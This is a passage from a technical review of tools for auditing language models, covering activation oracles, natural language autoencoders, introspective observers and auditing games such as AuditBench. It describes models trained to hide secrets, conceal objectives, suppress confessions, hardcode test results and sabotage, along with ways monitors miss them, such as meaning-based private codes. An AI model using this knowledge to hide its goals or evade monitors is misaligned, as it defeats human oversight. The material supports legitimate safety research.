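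In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In a second test, models followed an extra instruction written in Base64 and kept it secret. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. In a third, models had learned the user's gender but would not state it. The oracle was right about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

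Karvonen and colleagues also compared the oracle with methods that do not look inside the model. The best of these has the target model complete a user message that starts with "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks. On the third, an auditor would have done better without reading activations.

The scores also depend on choices that an auditor could not easily make, because comparing the options requires knowing the right answer. For each task, the researchers wrote two questions for the oracle and kept the one that worked better on validation data. An earlier version of the oracle, trained only on questions about instructions, scored 4.4% on the secret words when given activations from every token and 21.6% when given those from a single well-chosen token.

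An oracle might reconstruct the text that produced the activations and answer from that. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues finetuned models on facts about 100 invented people and recorded activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Oracles for three open models identified attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, against 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore extracted something that was not in the text. Their low scores are hard to interpret because the facts may often have been missing from the activations. The finetuned models answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions.

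### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Training an oracle to answer questions requires examples with known answers, but researchers rarely know what an activation contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by testing how well the activation can be rebuilt from a description of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both parts of the NLA, one that writes the description and one that rebuilds the activation, from copies of the target model.

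The describer, D, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation h in place of one token. It writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The rebuilder, R, reads only this text. It has the layers of the target up to the one that h came from, plus a final step that converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of h. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

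L = E_h E_{z∼D(h)} [ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A rebuilder that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance.

When the researchers used plain copies of the target, the describer produced nonsense because it had never seen an activation in place of a word, so they begin with supervised training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The describer learns to write these lists from the activation at the cut, and the rebuilder learns to predict the activation from the list. After this training, the rebuilder's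 predictions usually explain 30 to 40% of the variance. Opus never sees an activation, so its lists are guesses about what a model might be computing, and the researchers acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the describer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the rebuilder estimates the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions that led to the smallest errors more likely. Meanwhile, the rebuilder learns to predict the original activations from the new descriptions. After this stage, the NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the figure rose from 38% to 71% in a day and a half of training on 16 H100 chips.

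The loss depends on the text only through R(z), the activation that the rebuilder makes from it. Suppose the describer replaced every word with another according to a fixed codebook, and the rebuilder learned to reverse the substitution. The loss would be the same, but a person would see gibberish. The loss also does not penalise false statements. A false sentence has no effect on the loss if the rebuilder ignores it, and can lower the loss if the describer tends to write it for a certain kind of activation.

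The text stays readable mainly because the describer already writes sensible English after the supervised stage, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from that style. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs ended in garbled text even as the explained variance increased. Even in the final runs, the writing became steadily worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further optimisation would probably produce a private code between the two models.

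A good reconstruction can also leave out what an overseer cares about. The loss weights each part of an activation by how much it varies. If a suspicion of being tested accounts for 0.5% of the variance, omitting it from the description lowers the explained variance by about half a percentage point. An NLA that explains 70% of the variance already misses 30%, which is 60 times as much.

The descriptions are also long. At 500 tokens each, the descriptions for one layer of a thousand-token transcript total half a million tokens, which someone then has to search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and they often describe only a sample.

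### False details and private codes

NLA descriptions often make false claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from each description and judge them. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not cite. Most false claims were, like this one, close to the text's subject.

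Part of this difference would appear even if the NLA could read themes and details equally well. A vague guess such as "a historical text" is more likely to be right than the name of a particular chronicle, because it is true of more documents.

Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also true more often than claims that appeared once, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust repeated themes most as a rule of thumb. But the repetitions are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the describer can make the same mistake about each. The study also covers only claims about the input text, and claims about what the model suspects may be more or less reliable.

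The rebuilder can't reliably fact-check individual claims. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Deleting false claims related to the subject also had more effect than deleting unrelated ones. A claim that names the wrong chronicle may still help the rebuilder by indicating that the text is about Korean history.

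The same researchers tested for private codes by rewriting the descriptions. If the describer hid information in its choice or order of words, a paraphrase should destroy that information and make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing, shuffling the points and translating the text into French each lowered the explained variance only slightly, and the effect did not grow during training. Shortening the text to two or three sentences had a large effect, as expected, because it removes content.

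The paraphrase and translation tests provide good evidence against a code that depends on wording, but they would not detect a code that depends on meaning. If the describer mentioned a certain king whenever an activation had some unrelated property, the mention would survive both paraphrase and translation, and the rebuilder could still use it. A person would mistake the mention for an ordinary confabulation.

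Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more mixed results when they edited descriptions to change a model's behaviour. In the couplet about the carrot, a strong enough edit from rabbit to mouse removed the rabbit from Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time and produced some incoherent lines. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

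In the experiment with odd and even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" made odd answers more common, and a random edit of the same size had less effect. But the underlying behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

These results are stronger evidence that the rebuilder works than that the describer is accurate. They show that the rebuilder can turn a change in wording into a change in activation that affects the model as expected. The same change might have had that effect even if the original description had been wrong about what the activation contained.

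Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scored the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for three Claude models, though Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on one classification task. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but do not show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond the text.

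### What an oracle's confidence is worth

An auditor's question can itself cause errors in an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues finetuned describers from their NLAs to answer questions and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. In one test, they asked an oracle why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks the way it did. The oracle gave a fabricated explanation about how memorable a brand name was. They find such fabrications harder to recognise than those of an NLA, because the question gives the oracle a topic to build a plausible answer around. These oracles were trained on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

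Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess wrong and have no training in expressing uncertainty. An auditor could tolerate many wrong answers if something indicated which ones to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to obtain a confidence score. They used the secret-word task with 20 possible words and four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. Here the AUROC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

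| Source of the confidence score | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probabilities of five labels from "very low" to "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the tokens in the answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of all 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

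The first method, which asks the oracle to write its confidence as a number, is useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right. The second method asks the same question but reads the probabilities of fixed labels instead of letting the oracle write. It shows that the oracle's internal computation contains a signal of uncertainty missing from its written answer. The third method needs no extra output from the oracle and does much better than the written number.

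A confidence score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a probability. If an oracle gives 90% confidence to a set of answers and 60% of them are right, it is overconfident by 30 points. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 56 to 78 points for written confidence scores and 6 to 18 points for scores based on agreement among samples.

Free answers fail mostly because they are generic. Nearly all the wrong ones were "secret", "password", "yes" or blank, and named none of the 20 words. When Torrielli and colleagues had the same oracles score the candidate words on these failed cases, the secret word came first in a third to a half of them, so the oracles had extracted more information than their free answers contained. A fixed list helps because it excludes the generic words that would otherwise take probability from the right answer. In 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda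 found a similar problem in safety tasks, where about half of an oracle's free answers were too generic to check.

An auditor who suspects particular things should list them and have the oracle score each one. This makes the oracle more like a probe, since it can only choose among the listed options. Without a list, the auditor has to rely on the probability of the answer or on agreement among samples. Both gave a useful ranking on all four oracles, though ranking by probability scored only 0.67 on the weakest one.

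### A reader that leaves out what it has found

An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something might train an oracle on that model's own activations, expecting it to become a specialist. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this with their secret-word models. All their oracles were copies of Qwen3-8B with the same training tasks, and only the model that supplied the activations differed. For models trained purely to play the word game, the oracles recovered the secret word this often:

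| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or a close clue |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the most relevant activations did worst. The problem was specific to the word. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. On models trained to refuse any question about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

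The failing oracles did represent the word. A linear probe on an oracle's own activations at a late layer identified the word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. But when Bersia and Gaintseva converted the same activations into word probabilities, the secret word ranked low. They then removed the oracle's finetuning from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word, so the finetuning there seems to prevent the oracle from reporting it. The oracles were often confident in the wrong word, so the auditor could not have relied on low confidence scores to flag errors.

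The experiment does not establish why this happens. One possibility is that the secret word left a trace in every activation the oracle trained on but was hardly ever part of the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, the same could happen with any property that is always present in a model, such as a stable goal. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model would avoid the problem only if that version lacked the property.

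All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and five words. A reader trained on a model with a secret does not always fail this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA from a model with a hidden objective, and the NLA did mention the objective. But Bersia and Gaintseva show that a second reader can have a reading gap of its own, which an auditor would notice only by comparing it with another reader.

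### Training a model to report on itself

Probes, oracles and NLAs usually receive activations from one layer and a few tokens. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a reader that can use everything the model computed. The researchers add a new role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B, which otherwise acts as an assistant. The observer uses the same weights and can access the same activations, but it refers to the assistant in the third person. The researchers keep the observer's answers out of the assistant's context and reward it only for accuracy.

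The first stage is supervised. In half the examples, the observer sees a user's message and predicts something about how the assistant will respond. The right answer comes from five actual responses. In the other half, the researchers instruct the assistant to adopt a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, and the observer has to explain the response without seeing the instruction.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before it answers. The observer predicts how the assistant would behave if the prompt changed, or chooses which of several plausible properties the assistant's next response will have. Throughout, additional training keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour.

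The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that its training did not cover, including sycophancy, lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. These are the average scores:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but in the assistant role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| More capable model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
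| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

Training the assistant to answer such questions accounts for about 10 of the 13 points of improvement over simply asking it, and the separate role adds the other three. A system prompt that encourages honesty raises the honesty-trained assistant's score to 0.884, which narrows the observer's lead.

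The researchers take the poor results of the two larger models as evidence that access to the assistant's own weights helps. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that access, because both models also scored well below the transcript reader, which had no training on the observer's data. The larger models may have been worse judges to begin with, or the training may have made them worse.

The observer's best scores come from the probabilities it gives to two fixed answers. When it reasoned first and then stated a probability in words, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as that of a transcript reader that did likewise (0.822). Torrielli and colleagues found a similar loss when oracles wrote down their confidence. A developer could use the probabilities to raise an alarm automatically, but a human reviewer would read the observer's free-text explanations, and the study did not test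 whether those are accurate.

As a side effect, training the observer made the assistant easier for every other method to monitor. The score for asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The transcript reader improved only from 0.828 to 0.848, so changes in the assistant's visible behaviour probably do not explain all of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the ability to self-report may have carried over to the assistant's role, or that the assistant's activations may have become easier to decode.

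The observer and the assistant have the same weights, so training that made the assistant deceptive might make the observer deceptive too. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* therefore recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because that could teach the assistant to evade the observer. The study included no model with a planted objective, and its test of cheating on code had only 40 cases.

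### A planted signal of suspicion

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model with a visible signal of whether it recognised a test, which the blackmail example lacks. They finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the sign "§" to their answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it on edited examples to stop mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning, leaving the sign only in the final answer.

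When a system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, it used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 15% of ordinary user conversations. The sign almost disappeared when the prompt also said that the interaction was not an evaluation, so its use does depend on whether the interaction seems to be one. But the sign mostly tracked suspicion that a prompt was a test question. It tended to appear where the original model had written that suspicion down, and appeared slightly less often than average where the original model had suspected someone of probing its behaviour. On a set of agentic misalignment scenarios, similar to the blackmail test, it appeared in 0.2% of cases, and in only 0.4% when the prompt said outright that this was an evaluation.

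Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether readers of activations could predict the sign before the model wrote it. They compared ten probes, 22 variants of the Jacobian Lens and an activation oracle. The Jacobian Lens approximates the remaining layers of a model by their average effect, in order to find which words an activation makes more likely. Here it measured the probability of words related to evaluations. The researchers built all the readers from the original model, so none had seen the sign used in this way. These are the AUROC scores of the best version of each, just before the model starts to reason:

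| Data | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning tasks (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best version of each reader by its results on the same data. The BBH scores also mean very little, because every prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. None of the three readers did better than this.

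Four of the probes came from pairs of prompts that stated openly whether the model was being tested. For example, one prompt told the model "You are talking to a real user", and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. These probes had median scores of only 0.45 to 0.56. Evidently, a direction that separates open statements about testing does not separate cases in which the model has to infer whether it is being tested.

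One of these four directions was nevertheless the best at changing how often the sign appeared. Adding it to the activations raised the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. On ordinary conversations, it could raise the rate from 15% to 38% or lower it to 1%, but as a probe it predicted the sign no better than chance. A direction can therefore influence behaviour without predicting it, just as a probe can decode information that a model does not use.

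Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of these methods reliably detects unspoken awareness of evaluation, even in a model that responds to obvious cues. The low scores could mean either that the information was missing from the activations or that the readers failed to extract it. A probe trained on the sign itself and tested on kinds of prompts it had not seen would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe did well, that would point to a failure of the readers built from the original model. An auditor would have only readers of that kind, because a real model adds no sign to its answers.

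## Audits in which an investigator must act on what a reader reports

AUROC scores measure how well a reader does on its own. In an audit, an investigator has to decide where to apply the reader, pick out the relevant part of its output and turn that into a claim about the model. Researchers test this whole process with auditing games, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it.

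### A model that tries to please its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game with four teams of people in 2025. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that pursued whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters when developers train a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages in the target's training. The first included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to recommending a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 in its answers and to conceal why.

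An investigator who notices chocolate in a model's omelette recipe has found only a symptom of the model's objective. Identifying the objective is harder because the investigator has to connect dozens of unrelated habits to errors in reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task depended on access to the model's training data. Those data contain the documents about the Oxford paper, so an investigator who searches for "reward model" can read the answer in plain English. The three successes are therefore weak evidence that people could infer the objective from the model's answers or activations. A developer can search a real model's training data too, but an objective that arose by accident may not be described there.

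### Agents that repeat the game

Four teams are too few for comparing tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Developers can instead run an investigator agent as often as they like. This is a language model that examines a target model with tools and then reports its best guess at what is hidden. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

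That increase could occur without the investigator reading the evidence better in any single run. At a 13% success rate per run, at least one of four independent runs would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. If the researchers pooled more than a few runs, either the runs tended to fail together or the pooling step lost some correct findings.

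Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the rates may be higher than they would be with an unfamiliar model. The agent sometimes lost track of its progress in a long investigation, which a person would be unlikely to do, so what helps the agent may not help a human auditor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that sparse autoencoders had helped these agents win, but only when the autoencoder's training data included the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching for those documents.

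In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that help. They trained a sparse autoencoder and an NLA only on generic text. Their agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent investigated the target with various combinations of chat, the two autoencoders and a search of the training data.

Agents with the NLA found the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA across the answer, and found descriptions of the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. It did not reliably raise the success rate in any setting.

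The two readers started with different information. The researchers built the NLA from a copy of the target, whose weights already held the content of the Oxford documents, while the sparse autoencoder had only the generic text. An NLA description can therefore reflect what its own weights hold as well as what the activation contains. This does no harm in the game, where the goal is to find out what the model has learned. It would matter more if an auditor wanted to know what the model was processing at a particular moment.

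The activations do seem to matter, because the output of an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The researchers knew which layer to use because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have such work to rely on.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' final reports against a fixed rubric. A report counted as a success if it established that the target knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study or by citing internals in which the target labelled its own behaviour as such a bias. The researchers started from the 2025 grader but found that it gave too little credit for evidence from internals, so they added a clause to correct this. Two of them then marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them.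 The new clause seems reasonable, but it rewards the kind of evidence that an NLA produces. The 22 reports are not an independent check on the grader, because the researchers tuned it to match their marks. Success rates from 2025 and 2026 are not comparable because both the agent and the grader changed.

The NLA did not help agents that could search only the first-stage data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction from this strategy. These agents did better than agents with all the training data, which mostly searched the second stage because they expected the problem to originate there. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found. It mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to a common cause.

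### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool that works on one target may not work on others, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B. Each plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others need a trigger. For example, one is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another is to write the expected test results into the code when a programming problem is impossible to solve.

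The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half the models learned it from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. In a blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that at this stage models trained on conversations confessed the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on about 51%. Since a model that confesses is too easy to audit, the researchers trained all the models to stop confessing. One version of this training used only examples of evasive answers, while a stricter version also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions give 56 models.

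The investigator agent used Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and most settings gave it one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target model, for 896 runs per setting. Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier than a real audit, where somebody would have to check all ten.

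Three of the tools change how the target produces text. Prefilling forces its answer to begin with words that the agent chooses. User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a separate language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results to the agent. These are the success rates for several settings, including one with summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester, and one with activations shifted towards honesty:

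| Tool in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Shifting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three tools did not help the agent without scaffolding. All of the improvement came from the scaffolding, which consists of generating many varied inputs. The agent could in principle have done this itself.

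The 58.0% is also an average of very different results across targets. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% for models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 may write another one when it continues a raw text, so much of the best tool's success may come from how the researchers planted the behaviours.

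White-box tools, which use the target's internals, helped on some targets and hurt on others. The five tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two ways of shifting the target's activations. For models trained on documents and only mildly trained against confessing, they raised the agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. When targets had stricter training against confessing, agents with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse on average than agents with chat alone.

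The hardest targets combined conversations with the stricter training. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 22.2% of runs on these models, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. If a real model that hides something resembles this group, none of the tools tested would add much. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is closest to such a model, and they advise testing tools on many kinds of target.

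The models also had oddities that the researchers had not planted. While checking the agents' transcripts, the researchers noticed that some models were inventing replies from the user. They traced this to a fault in the training data, corrected it, retrained the models and reran the experiments. Llama may have other unplanted quirks, and an agent that found one would get no credit for it.

### Evidence that the agent fails to use

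Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. In one test, a language model received all of a tool's output in a single prompt and made ten guesses at the answer. In another, a grader that knew the right answer judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but still failed to help the investigator agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

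Agents often leave a useful tool unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. For behaviours that the scaffolded version of this tool reliably revealed, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. With prefilling, agents often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

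Noisy output can also draw the agent away from productive work. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries identified the behaviour of the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they identified that of the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Shifting activations towards honesty often led targets to admit to faults that they didn't have.

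The third reason is that an agent can see the evidence but still fail to form the right hypothesis. For the model that writes expected test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder returned features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". These features point towards the behaviour, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Those questions would rarely expose the behaviour, which appears when a problem is impossible to solve. The agent would have had to guess that the model might cheat on tests and then construct a problem where cheating was the only way to pass.

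Agents also misinterpreted black-box evidence. One model becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for ordinary sycophancy.

In these cases, the sparse autoencoder has turned activations into English labels, but the agent fails to draw the conclusions the labels allow. The reading gap has therefore recurred between the labels and the agent. Because the agent's error is one of judgement, another tool for translating or searching would not correct it.

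The size of this new gap is uncertain. A grader that already knows about the cheating will recognise a feature about programming formats as a clue much more easily than an investigator who does not know what to look for. The grader also sees no output from an ordinary model, whose activations might produce the same feature on the same prompts. The test with ten guesses is a fairer benchmark because the guesser does not know the answer either.

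Agents moved from evidence to hypothesis more easily when the model they were auditing was sceptical of AI regulation. On the version trained on documents and mildly trained against confessing, they identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder, which returned features for AI governance and regulation, and 14 with the activation oracle. Once an agent learns the subject from a label, it only has to ask the model for its opinion of a particular law to see the bias.

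Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may need less scaffolding. Even so, the results for noisy tools are a warning to developers who add a second reader to an existing review, since the reviewer may stop doing something that used to work.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Narrow finetuning leaves readable traces, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the same kinds of tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected responses from ordinary models and investigated each by editing the prompt. For example, when they asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code, it misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters a and b, it made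 the mistake in only one of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

Each of these experiments yields a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 acts as the predictor. It receives the transcript and the claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions it can also call an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

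None of the three tools improved predictions over the transcript alone. This held for both target models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, and with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The predictor did consider the tools' output, which sometimes led it to the right answer but in other cases was misleading or left out what mattered.

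The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt that the edit changes and the resulting behaviour, but they almost never stated that one caused the other. The NLA's output did so for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. In an auditing game, the investigator can often manage without a causal statement. A model with a secret word has that word in its activations even when the prompt is unrelated to it, so the investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so the investigator has nothing out of place to find.

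*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites this work as evidence that current tools such as activation oracles give interpretability agents no clear gains. That claim is too broad for planted behaviours, since the oracle raised success on the AI regulation behaviour from 1 run in 16 to 14 in 16. The null result is convincing for natural behaviours, but the tools may have failed to help because the causal information is absent from the activations at a single layer. Recovering it may require access to the model's weights.

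Defenders of these tools often argue that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which investigators can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA this way, and report that Opus could guess the cause in each from a description of the behaviour. The people who wrote those descriptions already knew the causes, which may have helped Opus. Even so, investigators should check what a capable model would have guessed without the second reader before crediting that reader with a discovery.

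Anyone with access to these models could check each claim by running the edit, so the predictions have no practical use in themselves. Karvonen and colleagues intend them as a stand-in for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a refusal. An auditor has less reason to trust a tool on those questions if it can't help with the easier ones.

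They also trained models to explain their own behaviour in words, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A second reader's report can therefore help a less capable investigator but harm a more capable one.

### People and machines on the same material

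Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied audits in which a person investigates and an AI system is the second reader. They had 71 people test shopping assistants for failures, both with and without help from three AI agents. One agent suggested scenarios to try, another pointed out possible failures in the assistants' responses, and the third drafted the report. With this help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks.

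Park and colleagues intended the auditors to make the final decision on what counted as a failure, but the auditors often accepted the agent's assessments and drafts with little change. An agent that proposes tests can help a person search more widely, but if it also judges the results, it may in practice replace the person who is supposed to check it. The study compares people with and without AI help, so it does not measure how well the agents would have done alone.

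In a smaller test, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two harmless models. Labelling five models by coin toss would get them all right one time in 32, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the AuditBench models were difficult because they concealed their behaviour, and these saboteurs did not try to.

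*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and machines on the same records of AI safety research. Human auditors with AI help scored an AUROC of 0.59 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of the planted flaws were not found by any human auditor.

An investigator also has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and in August 2026 experienced people were still better at this than models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

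These pairs have no right answer apart from the experts' preferences, so the 77% figure depends heavily on how Baig and colleagues chose them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements two at a time and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points. Before the discussion, agreement between researchers was just 53%. The 77% therefore applies to relatively clear cases, and a model would have no stable standard to match on proposals that divide the experts.

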